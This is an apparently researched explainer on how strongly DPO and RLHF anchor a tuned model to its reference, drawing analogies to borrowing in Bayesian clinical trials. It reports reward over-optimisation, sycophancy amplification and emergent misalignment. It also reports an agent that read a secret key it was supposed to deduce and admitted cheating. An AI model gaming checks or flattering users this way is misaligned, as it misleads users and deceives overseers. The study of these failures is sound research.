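Analysts can also create the mismatch by choosing historical studies based on their results. In the simulations in *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials using External Controls* (2025), rules that favoured historical studies with low response rates increased power but also increased bias and false positives.

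### The largest β that reverses a wrong ranking

When β is too high in DPO, the tuned model can keep ranking two answers as the reference did, even though most people prefer the other order. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the answers' rewards is

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Substituting this into the formula for π_opt gives the ideal tuned model's margin for A over B:

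m_opt = m_ref + logit(p) / β.

If most raters prefer A but the reference favours B, logit(p) is positive and m_ref is negative. The tuned model reverses the ranking only if m_opt is above zero, which requires

β < logit(p) / |m_ref|.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) proves the formula for the ideal margin, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the same condition in terms of rewards. The table works through two invented cases.

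| | p = 0.73, reference margin −3 | p = 0.6, reference margin −20 |
|---|---|---|
| β must be below | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Tuned margin at β = 1 | −2.0 | −19.6 |
| Tuned margin at β = 0.1 | 6.9 | −15.9 |
| Tuned margin at β = 0.01 | 96 | 20.5 |

At β = 0.1, training easily corrects the first pair. In the second pair, the answer that most people reject is still about 8 million times as probable as the other under the tuned model. The odds also change abruptly around the threshold. For the second pair, setting β 10% below it gives a margin of 2.2 nats, or odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of the better answer.

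The calculation assumes that the developer knows p, but most preference datasets record only one choice per pair. Treating that choice as a unanimous preference would make p equal to 1, and any β would then be low enough. Chen and colleagues warn against treating one person's choice this way.

The threshold also assumes that training reaches the optimum and that learning one pair does not affect another. Real models share weights across all pairs. In the three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues, this sharing was enough to put the top two answers in the wrong order, even with a neutral reference. A β below the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

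Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives whenever some pair fails the condition. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' proof, in which both methods have the same optimum whether the margin at that optimum is positive or negative. The methods can differ in practice, for instance when DPO treats single labels as certain, but a wrong final ranking alone doesn't show that their objectives differ.

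### How often DPO reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly. Well-known open models that had already been preference-tuned scored below 60% on most common datasets. For four of these models, the researchers also used the formula above to calculate the accuracy that perfect training would have achieved over a range of β. The figures below are for the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions.

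| Model | Measured accuracy | Ideal, least favourable β | Ideal, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 90% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 67% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 91% | 99% |

Adjusting for length raised the measured accuracies to 53% or 54%, still far below the ideal. The ideal figures are somewhat too high, because they treat a unanimous vote as an almost certain preference. Even so, perfect training at the least favourable β would have done much better, so most of the gap must come from training that ended far from the optimum, not from the anchor's effect on the optimum itself.

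Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH dataset, with three random seeds for each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they show in detail, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss reached its lowest point, the model had corrected less than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

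They also prove that a model ranks a pair correctly only once its DPO loss on that pair falls to

−log σ(β · |m_ref|)

or lower, if the reference ranked it wrongly. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. To reverse a reference margin of −20, the loss has to fall to 0.13 at β = 0.1, but only to 0.60 at β = 0.01. The model has to gain 20 nats in either case. With the higher β, however, the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12 by the time it gets there, compared with 0.45 for the lower β. A strong anchor can therefore leave wrong rankings in place even when its ideal optimum would correct them.

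This is the premature satisfaction described earlier. In ordinary DPO, every pair begins with the same weight, and the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly just need a larger change to be ranked correctly. Some accounts are therefore wrong about when the problem starts. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), for example, attributes it to a misranking reference that pushes the loss into a region with small gradients.

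### What later experiments add

Liu and colleagues' sweep supports a role for β, since ranking accuracy rose each time they lowered it, even when the output became degenerate.

Later training methods handle the contradicted pairs in opposite ways. Yuan and colleagues' HyPO strengthens the training signal from them. *FocalPO* (2025) builds on the finding that DPO can't correct misranked pairs, and concentrates training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, DPO had a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 21.9%, FocalPO 25.4%, and HyPO's clipping rule alone 28.5%. FocalPO's gain suggests that a model's answers can improve without a stronger signal from the contradicted pairs.

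A direct repair brings modest gains. Yang and colleagues add a margin that the preferred answer has to overcome, which in theory can guarantee a correct ranking on every training pair. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.1% to 26.6% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 28.9% to 32.6%.

### Which faults survive

The threshold also applies to kinds of answer, such as true and false ones, if all answers of the same kind have the same reward. The reference margin is then the log-odds of one kind against the other, which a developer can estimate by sampling the reference many times. Comparing kinds avoids the huge margins that come from summing log-probabilities over a long answer.

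Suppose the reference gives the worse kind of answer 95% of the time, a margin of −2.94. The table shows how the threshold depends on what raters notice. The percentages are invented.

| Fault in the reference | Raters who prefer the better answer | β must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Helps with dangerous requests | 99% | 1.56 |
| Repeats a misconception that most raters recognise | 73% | 0.34 |
| Repeats a misconception that few raters recognise | 55% | 0.07 |
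| Shows a bias that raters don't notice | 50% | no value works |

Subtle faults are the most likely to survive a strong anchor, but weakening the anchor doesn't always help. Let p be the probability that a rater prefers the true answer to the false one. If most raters share a misconception, logit(p) is negative, and lowering β makes the false answer more common. Only better labels can fix this, or a bias that raters don't notice.

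Reversing the ranking isn't enough for an unsafe habit. At β = 1, the model in the first row prefers the safe answer but still gives the unsafe one 16% of the time. To leave a final margin of at least M, β must be no higher than

logit(p) / (|m_ref| + M).

An unsafe rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a margin of 9.2 nats, so β would have to be about 0.38 or lower. These calculations cover only the kinds of prompt in the preference data, and the correction may or may not carry over to other prompts.

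The low flip rate that Chen and colleagues found on HH is the closest measurement to these cases. The dataset covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so some of the wrong rankings that remained may have favoured unsafe answers. But the rate combines all kinds of pairs, and it doesn't measure how often the tuned model behaves unsafely.

### When a strong anchor is right

An anchor that preserves the reference's wrong rankings also protects its correct ones from bad labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer B to answer A, and the reference favours B by 3 nats. A panel of three raters will favour A in 35% of cases, usually by two votes to one. If a developer treats a two-to-one vote for A as a preference probability p of 2/3, logit(p) is 0.69, and any β below 0.23 lets the mistaken vote reverse the correct ranking.

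Random labelling errors weaken the evidence even when there are many labels. If 73% of raters prefer A but a fifth of all labels are flipped by accident, the recorded share is about 64%. To overturn a reference margin of −3, β must then be below 0.19 instead of 0.33. A developer could lower β to compensate, but that would also let the model follow more of the errors on other pairs.

This argument depends on the reference containing information about quality that the labels lack. The evidence for that is weak on UltraFeedback. Yuan and colleagues found that even their strongest reference disagreed with about 45% of the labels there, although differences in answer length may explain part of the disagreement.

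There is better evidence that the anchor protects the ability to write good answers. Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference margin in the DPO loss by a factor γ and trained Pythia 2.8B at nine values from 0 to 2. The ideal margin becomes

γ · m_ref + logit(p) / β,

so γ works as a discount exponent on the reference while β stays fixed. This is closer to a trial statistician's adjustment of a0 than the runs by Slocum and colleagues, though it keeps the sharpening from a small β and allows exponents above 1.

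Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights stayed close to the reference's. Once the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The same thing happened during an ordinary DPO run, even as the test loss kept improving. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages writing ability learned in pretraining. If so, a developer may reasonably accept some wrong rankings in exchange for better text.

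Noisy labels alone don't require a stronger anchor for the whole dataset. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reduces the weight of pairs whose labels look wrong and leaves the others at full weight. In its simulations, when 20% or 30% of labels were flipped, this method estimated preferences more accurately than the other loss functions tested. With clean labels, its error was slightly higher than DPO's (0.178 versus 0.162). The simulations compare loss functions, so they don't show whether a higher β would have worked as well.

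### Symptoms of an anchor that is too strong

The clearest warning sign is high reward accuracy with low ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy, which the benchmark RewardBench uses, counts a DPO model as correct on a pair if its log-probability margin between the preferred and rejected answers is higher than the reference's. If training moves that margin from −20 to −16, the pair counts as correct, although the model still strongly favours the rejected answer. A model could therefore score 100% without reversing any of the reference's rankings.

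| Symptom | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference stays low | Too few steps or too low a learning rate |
| Reward accuracy is high but ranking accuracy is poor | Training stopped early, or preferred answers are longer |
| Margins barely change on pairs the reference ranks wrongly | Raters are almost evenly divided, or many labels are wrong |

If several people have rated each pair, a developer can tell whether the problem is a strong anchor or unfinished training. At the optimum, the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen by logit(p)/β nats relative to that of the rejected one, where p is the share of raters who prefer it. With p = 0.73 and β = 0.1, that is 9.9 nats. If similar pairs have gained only 2 nats on average, the anchor still leaves room for a much larger gain, and the developer should try longer training or a higher learning rate before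 lowering β. If the gains have levelled off near 9.9 nats and the rankings are still wrong, β is too high for those pairs.

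## What goes wrong when the anchor is weak or absent

A trial statistician who sets a0 to zero loses precision and little else. In the running example, the estimate is then the response rate among the new patients, which is unbiased however much the old patients differed. Weakening a language model's anchor, even to zero, is not safe in the same way. Training then depends more on a learned reward that has its own errors, and a small β makes the model respond more strongly to those errors.

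### Reward over-optimisation

In reward over-optimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls. Researchers had often seen this but rarely measured it before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran a large set of controlled experiments for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As Ackermann and colleagues did later, they used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

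They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in nearly all runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Either way, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. In the PPO runs, the gain in gold score followed

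R = d · (b − c · log d),

where b and c depend on the proxy. For best-of-n the fit was d · (b − c · d). Gao and colleagues chose that second formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

It follows from the PPO formula that a model at k times the best distance, where distance is the square root of KL, keeps k · (1 − log k) of the best gain, whatever b and c are. The model loses about 8% of that gain at twice the best KL, about 5% at half, 39% at four times, and all of it at 7.4 times. The peak is therefore fairly broad, but an unpenalised run doesn't stay near it. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose all of its gain.

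More preference data and larger proxies both improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Language model size mattered less than one might expect, since the gold scores for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO formula to DPO-style methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the fit has half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for answer length didn't fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

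### How much movement the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the best KL depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. The true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true quality is at most

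σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the minimum comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the labels carry no information about the rest. At best, the model picks the top answer among the suitable ones, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

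KL beyond log(1 + 2pM) therefore can't raise this ceiling, and it gives the model more room to exploit errors. If p were 1, the most generous case, 60,000 comparisons would support 11.7 nats and 600,000 would support 14.0. Ten times as many labels would raise the ceiling on the gain by about 9%. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula can't be used to set a KL target, but it suggests that a developer who collects far more labels should loosen the anchor only slightly.

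Aouad and colleagues tested their square-root-of-a-logarithm curve with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward.

### How far reward errors can grow

A reward model can be accurate on the answers it learned from and badly wrong on the answers a tuned model produces. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average error on the tuned model's answers is at most

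√(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution).

Here χ² measures how far the tuned model's prompts and answers have moved from that distribution. To derive the bound, let w be the ratio of an answer's probability under the tuned model to its probability in the training distribution, and let e be the reward error on that answer. The tuned model's average error equals the average of w · e over the training distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(average of w²) · √(average of e²), where both averages are also over the training distribution. The average of w² is 1 + χ² by definition.

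Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.1. At χ² = 3 the bound is 0.2, so a model with an average learned reward of 0.8 has a true average of at least 0.6. At χ² = 99 the bound is 1.0, which is uninformative because rewards only run from 0 to 1.

It takes little optimisation to make the bound useless. If the reward model was trained on the reference's own answers to the same kinds of prompt, best-of-n sampling gives 1 + χ² = n²/(2n − 1). The best of 8 answers has a χ² of about 3.3, and the best of 200 has a χ² of about 99, although its KL divergence from the reference is only 4.3 nats. More generally, χ² is at least e^KL − 1, so any model more than 4.6 nats from the reference has a χ² above about 99, and the bound is useless for it. Two of Kruzhilov's DPO runs ended more than half a nat per token from the reference, or roughly 50 nats over a 100-token answer.

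When the bound is loose, accuracy on the old answers no longer guarantees anything about the new ones, though the actual error may still be small. The root-mean-square error is also hard to know in practice, because preference pairs don't reveal the true reward.

The distance in the bound is measured from the reward model's training data, which need not match the reference. A developer can therefore reduce this distance without a stronger anchor by collecting new labels on the current model's answers. This may partly explain why one online DPO sweep did best at β = 0.002. The distance also depends on the prompts, which β does not control. If users ask questions unlike those in the preference data, the reward model may be unreliable even if the tuned model has barely moved from the reference.

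### Answers that don't end

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, removed the reference term from an otherwise regularised method. Their algorithm, DAR, maximises reward minus

β · [α · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t)],

where π_t is the model as it stood at the latest step. The first term is the usual anchor, and the second only limits how far each step can go. Lowering α steadily improved the scores and lengthened the answers. At α = 0 the model began exploiting the reward. Its answers were needlessly long, and 8% of them lacked the token that marks the end of an answer.

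That run still had a penalty at every step, so limiting the size of each step was no substitute for the reference. The formula explains why. Once training settles, π_t is itself the optimum, and solving for it gives

π ∝ π_ref · exp(r / (α · β)).

Leaving aside how DAR rescales rewards, the lasting anchor strength is α · β. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.1, it is 0.005. If α = 0, it is zero however large β is. A moving reference that keeps resetting to the current model has the same weakness.

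The 8% figure comes from one ablation on a helpfulness dataset. It fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that the end-of-answer token lost more probability than any other as they lowered β in DPO.

### When weaker anchoring makes a model more sycophantic

A sycophantic model agrees with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes this more common. With β as the anchor strength (they use the symbol for its inverse), their result amounts to

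new odds of agreeing = old odds · m_agree / m_correct,

where each m is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's answers of that kind. Sycophancy increases whenever m_agree is larger.

With a strong anchor, the kind of answer with the higher average reward becomes more common. With a weak anchor, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the average of exp(r/β), so the kind with the lower average reward can become more common instead. Suppose the reference agrees with a false claim 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% earn 0 and 5% earn 2, perhaps because those few are unusually warm and fluent.

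| β | How often the tuned model agrees |
|---|---|
| Very large | 30% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 0.34 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

A developer who tested only β = 1 would conclude that training reduces sycophancy. The numbers are invented, but Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, they added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The model was explicitly instructed to agree or correct, so the percentage may differ for answers written without such instructions.

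Raising β limits the damage but also weakens everything else the model learns from the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting β · log(m_agree / m_correct) from the reward of agreeing answers whenever that number is positive. At β = 0.25 in the example, the deduction is 0.25 and agreement stays at 30%. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which the model might learn to evade. They haven't tested the method in training.

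### Forgetting

A model that moves far from its reference can also lose skills that the new training doesn't cover. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that forgetting tracks the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured only on prompts from the new task. In a small network trained to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, a quadratic function of KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network lost its ability to recognise clothing (R² = 0.96). The fit was looser for language models, with an R² of 0.71.

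The language model was Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning lost much less on unrelated benchmarks than supervised fine-tuning did. The reinforcement learning runs stayed closer to the starting model even without a KL penalty, because the model trains on answers it already produces with reasonable probability.

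A control experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues strengthens the KL explanation. For the digit task, they could calculate the fully correct set of labels that required the least movement from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So the training algorithm seems to affect forgetting mainly through how far it moves the model.

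The KL in this result runs in the opposite direction to the usual penalty, averaging over the reference model's answers. If the fine-tuned model drops half of the reference's behaviour, the usual penalty can stay small, as shown earlier, but the KL in the other direction is infinite. A developer who logs only the penalty could miss the kind of movement that this result links to forgetting.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve a model's other abilities. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model gained where the other lost. Training also often raised single-attempt success while lowering the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. In some cases both measures rose. On a planning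 task that the Qwen model had rarely solved, single-attempt success went from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

The losses may occur because the trained model uses fewer kinds of solution. Over 16 answers to a question, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies before training and 2.66 after. In Cheng and colleagues' theoretical model, any positive β, however small, preserves the original proportions among equally good strategies for a training problem. When β is exactly zero, the trained model ends up using only the valid strategy that was most probable at the start. If this holds in practice, a tiny penalty and no penalty could have quite different effects on variety.

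### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers, such as subtly harmful medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents it (*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). They added the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, to ordinary supervised training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain.

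| Harmful training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | In domain, no penalty | In domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the general misalignment in every case, though each figure comes from a single run. The last two columns show that it also held back whatever the data taught. The lessons in that data were harmful, but the penalty could hold back harmless ones too. On algebra problems that swapped the meanings of operators such as + and ×, the model reached 30% to 38% accuracy with ordinary training but only 0% or 1% with the penalty. On a Faroese question-answering task, which the model also couldn't do beforehand, it scored slightly higher with the penalty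 than without it (44.6% against 41.6%). A smaller coefficient might have let the model learn the swapped operators too.

Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding that a little further training without the penalty brings the broad misalignment back.

Overall they preferred another defence, which mixes in ordinary instruction data, about 5% of the total. They chose examples to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than an aligned one does, and left out refusals. This reduced general misalignment about as much as the KL penalty did, or more, and the model still learned the swapped operators. Like InstructGPT's pretraining term, this defence is closer to a power prior than the KL penalty is, although the added examples weren't the data that had originally made the model safe.

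### Why a KL penalty can fail

In their PPO experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping training earlier. At any distance from the starting model, runs with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, but the penalised runs had a higher proxy score. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. Ackermann and colleagues' reference resets raised the gold score for the same learned reward, so better training paths exist, but increasing β may not lead to them.

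The penalty can also fail because of rare, enormous reward errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best model become arbitrarily useful.

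To illustrate the difference, suppose the chance that the reference produces an answer overrated by at least R points is e^(−R) in the light-tailed case and 1/R² in the heavy-tailed case. The tuned model gives such answers a small share of the time, just often enough to raise its average reward by at least one point.

| Share of answers | Points of error | KL cost, light tail | KL cost, heavy tail |
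|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.68 nats | 0.14 nats |
| 1% | 100 | 0.94 nats | 0.036 nats |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.99 nats | 0.006 nats |

When reward errors have a heavy tail, the model can get the same false reward with less and less KL divergence from the reference by giving rarer and more extreme answers. No value of the KL penalty weight β prevents this, but limiting rewards to a fixed range does, because a rare answer can then add very little to the average reward.

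The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, so the heavy-tailed case is more a warning about future rewards than an explanation of today's failures. Their optimistic result for light tails also doesn't match the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise would slow the gains but never reverse them, so the errors in their proxies must have had some other structure.

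A third problem comes from the reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a reference that predicts what a trusted person would do. An uncertain predictor must give some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gives a harmful action a probability of one in a million, a model that always takes that action has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.4 points of reward, which a capable model might easily recover. Cohen and colleagues prove that the constraint becomes unreliable for advanced agents. They say current systems are too weak to fail in precisely this way, though a fine-tuning experiment gave them some evidence that the result matters in practice.

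Implementation choices can also weaken the anchor. Many training programs clip the log-ratio in the penalty so that a few extreme answers don't destabilise training. If the limit is 5 nats, an answer with a log-ratio of 50 nats gets the same penalty as one at 5. Tang and colleagues show that clipping reduces sampling noise but leaves an error that more data won't remove.

### The case for no reference penalty

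Several methods work without a reference penalty, so the harms above aren't inevitable. In preference tuning, ORPO replaces the reference with a supervised loss on the preferred answers, and SimPO compares log-probabilities per token. He et al. compared SimPO with ordinary DPO as baselines for their own method, using Qwen2-7B and three random seeds, and measured win rates against the starting model.

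| Task | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 67.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpful dialogue | 81.3% | 86.5% |
| Harmless dialogue | 77.9% | 68.3% |

SimPO scored higher on helpfulness but almost ten points lower on harmlessness. We can't conclude from one comparison that dropping the reference caused the difference, because the two losses differ in other ways. A developer who wants to use SimPO should still check safety separately. Both ORPO and SimPO also retain some anchoring. ORPO's supervised loss ties the model to the preferred answers, and SimPO usually starts from a supervised checkpoint and trains briefly, which limits how far the model can move from that checkpoint.

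The stronger case comes from agents that use tools. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained without a KL penalty, and Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a method for agents that work through a computer's command line, also uses a zero-KL objective.

The best-documented example is *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which trained command-line agents on about 13,600 generated tasks and used programs to check the results. Its 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also improved on tests outside the training set, from 46.2% to 55.3% on a software-repair benchmark and from 72.2% to 93.3% on competition mathematics. Those tests involve similar skills, so they wouldn't reveal a loss in other areas, such as conversational ability.

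TMax training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. The developers tried a small KL penalty. According to Lambert, who worked on TMax, it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has β = 0. The team made more progress with larger groups of attempts per task, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer and more reliable test environments. In one case, training collapsed at 300 steps but ran smoothly to 1,000 after the team reduced noise from the infrastructure.

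TMax limits the distance between the model being updated and the slightly older copy that generated the attempts, rather than the distance from the original reference. Long agent runs take so much time that the two models can drift apart, so TMax ignores tokens on which they disagree too much. Lambert argues that for agents this drift now causes more trouble than distance from the original reference.

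### How far the argument carries over to learned preferences

Lambert argues that these recipes can do without an anchor because checkable rewards are harder to over-optimise than learned ones, and because training on the model's own answers keeps it fairly close to the reference anyway.

The first reason depends on the quality of the checks. An AI judge found that 76% of the original TMax tasks had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and that another 11% leaked the answer. Repairing or dropping those tasks raised the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 27.3% to 29.6%. Even so, the finished model sometimes cheated. In one task it read a secret key that it was supposed to deduce, described this as cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the result, which scored zero. A learned preference score has no tests to repair, so the first reason mostly doesn't apply to it.

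The second reason does apply to online preference training, but training on the model's own answers does little to protect against a faulty reward. Gao and colleagues' PPO runs did this without a KL penalty, and the gold score still fell. DAR also trained on its own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues' evidence is about forgetting, and their rewards depended only on whether an answer was correct. The second reason doesn't apply to offline DPO, because its answers come from a fixed dataset.

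A developer who trains on learned preferences without an anchor needs another safeguard, such as stopping early, using fresh labels or capping the reward. A model trained on reliable automatic checks may need only a limit on how far it drifts from its recent policy.

### Signs that the anchor is too weak

| Sign | When it may be harmless |
|---|---|
| KL from the reference keeps rising | The reward comes from reliable checks and other scores are steady |
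| The learned reward rises while independent scores fall | The fall is within the noise between checkpoints |
| Answers become longer, repeat themselves or don't end | The prompts call for longer answers, or a token limit cut them off |
| Unrelated skills decline | The answer format changed and the grader no longer reads it correctly |

Rising KL is the weakest of these signs on its own. Lambert shows a healthy run on OLMo 2 7B with β = 0 in which KL climbed and then fluctuated while the reward improved, though he says a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. Falling scores from an independent judge are the strongest sign, provided the judge doesn't share the reward model's biases. For example, a judge that also scores long answers higher would miss the most common failure.

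Saved checkpoints can help distinguish a weak anchor from a bad reward. If an earlier checkpoint beats the final one on independent scores, the run went too far. The developer can use that checkpoint or train again with a larger β, and the two may give similar results, based on Gao and colleagues' evidence. If no checkpoint beats the starting model, even at a small KL, the reward probably favored the wrong behavior from the beginning, and a stronger anchor would only slow the damage.

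## Checking the chosen strength before accepting the model

After ruling out a bad reward, a developer still has to decide whether the model trained at the chosen β is good enough to keep. Trial statisticians have to defend a similar choice to regulators, and do much of that work before they see any new data.

### What regulators ask of a trial that borrows

The FDA announced its draft guidance on Bayesian trials on January 12, 2026, and invited comments for 60 days. The draft isn't binding, and the FDA labels it "not for implementation". No final version seems to have appeared.

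The FDA wants the sponsor (the company or institution behind a trial) to write the full prior into the protocol and justify the discount. The sponsor commits in advance to either a static discount, such as a fixed a0, or a rule that sets the discount by how well the old and new data agree. Sponsors should also list the sources they left out and explain why, which makes it harder to borrow only from trials with favorable results.

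In the running example, 30 of 100 old controls and 20 of 40 new ones responded, a gap of 2.3 standard deviations at full borrowing. Under one rule that Calderazzo and colleagues describe, the analyst ignores the old data if the gap exceeds t standard deviations. A limit of t = 2 discards the old trial, while t = 2.5 can keep some of it. The timing matters because an analyst who sets t after seeing the gap can choose whether to keep or discard the old data.

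Sponsors also simulate the trial before running it. The simulations should cover every plausible degree of conflict, including the case where the drug has no effect in the new population. The FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the sponsor will use on the real data, from the design priors, which generate the simulated truths. At least some design priors should be pessimistic, because a simulation that draws its truths from the analysis prior can't show what happens when that prior is wrong.

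How to score the simulations is less settled. In ordinary trials, sponsors almost always cap the one-sided false-positive rate at 2.5%. For a trial that borrows, the FDA may agree to drop this cap, and the sponsor then reports other quantities, such as the share of positive conclusions that are correct. The FDA also advises against using the false-positive rate to measure how much a prior borrows, partly because that rate is calculated assuming no effect, while the prior is built on there being one.

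Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that borrowing never gives more power than an ordinary test with the same false-positive rate. *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (2023) illustrates this limit for a fixed exponent of 0.5. A sponsor who reports a gain in power should therefore also report the accompanying increase in the false-positive rate.

After the trial, the sponsor reports the results under other reasonable priors, including some that borrow more and some that borrow less. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that one industry group fears sponsors could find these and other expectations too burdensome. The EMA is planning its own guideline for Europe, and its concept paper quotes an international standard that allows Bayesian methods when the conclusions are "sufficiently robust".

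### Tipping-point analysis

A tipping-point analysis tests robustness by varying the strength of borrowing until the conclusion changes. The FDA draft doesn't name this analysis, but it fits the request for results at several strengths.

Suppose the new trial in the running example also has 40 treated patients, of whom 26 responded. The sponsor will declare success if the probability of a benefit is at least 97.5%. The table uses a normal approximation.

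| a0 | Estimated benefit | Probability of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 points | 91.5% |
| 0.057 (Reznik's exponent) | 17 points | 95.1% |
| 0.13 | 20 points | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 26 points | 99.8% |
| 1 | 29 points | above 99.9% |

The tipping point is a0 = 0.13, so the drug meets the success criterion only if the old trial counts as at least 13 patients. A sponsor who had fixed a0 at 0.5 would meet the criterion comfortably. But under Reznik's formula, the old trial would count as only about 6 patients, and a reviewer who finds that more reasonable would not accept the conclusion.

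An analyst can also hold the borrowing fixed and change the old data. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) shifts every outcome from an outside source by a constant, refits the model, and looks for the smallest shift that changes whether a 95% interval excludes zero. At a0 = 0.5 in the example, the conclusion no longer holds once 45 of the 100 old controls respond instead of 30. That 15-point shift is smaller than the 20-point gap observed between old and new controls, which casts doubt on the conclusion.

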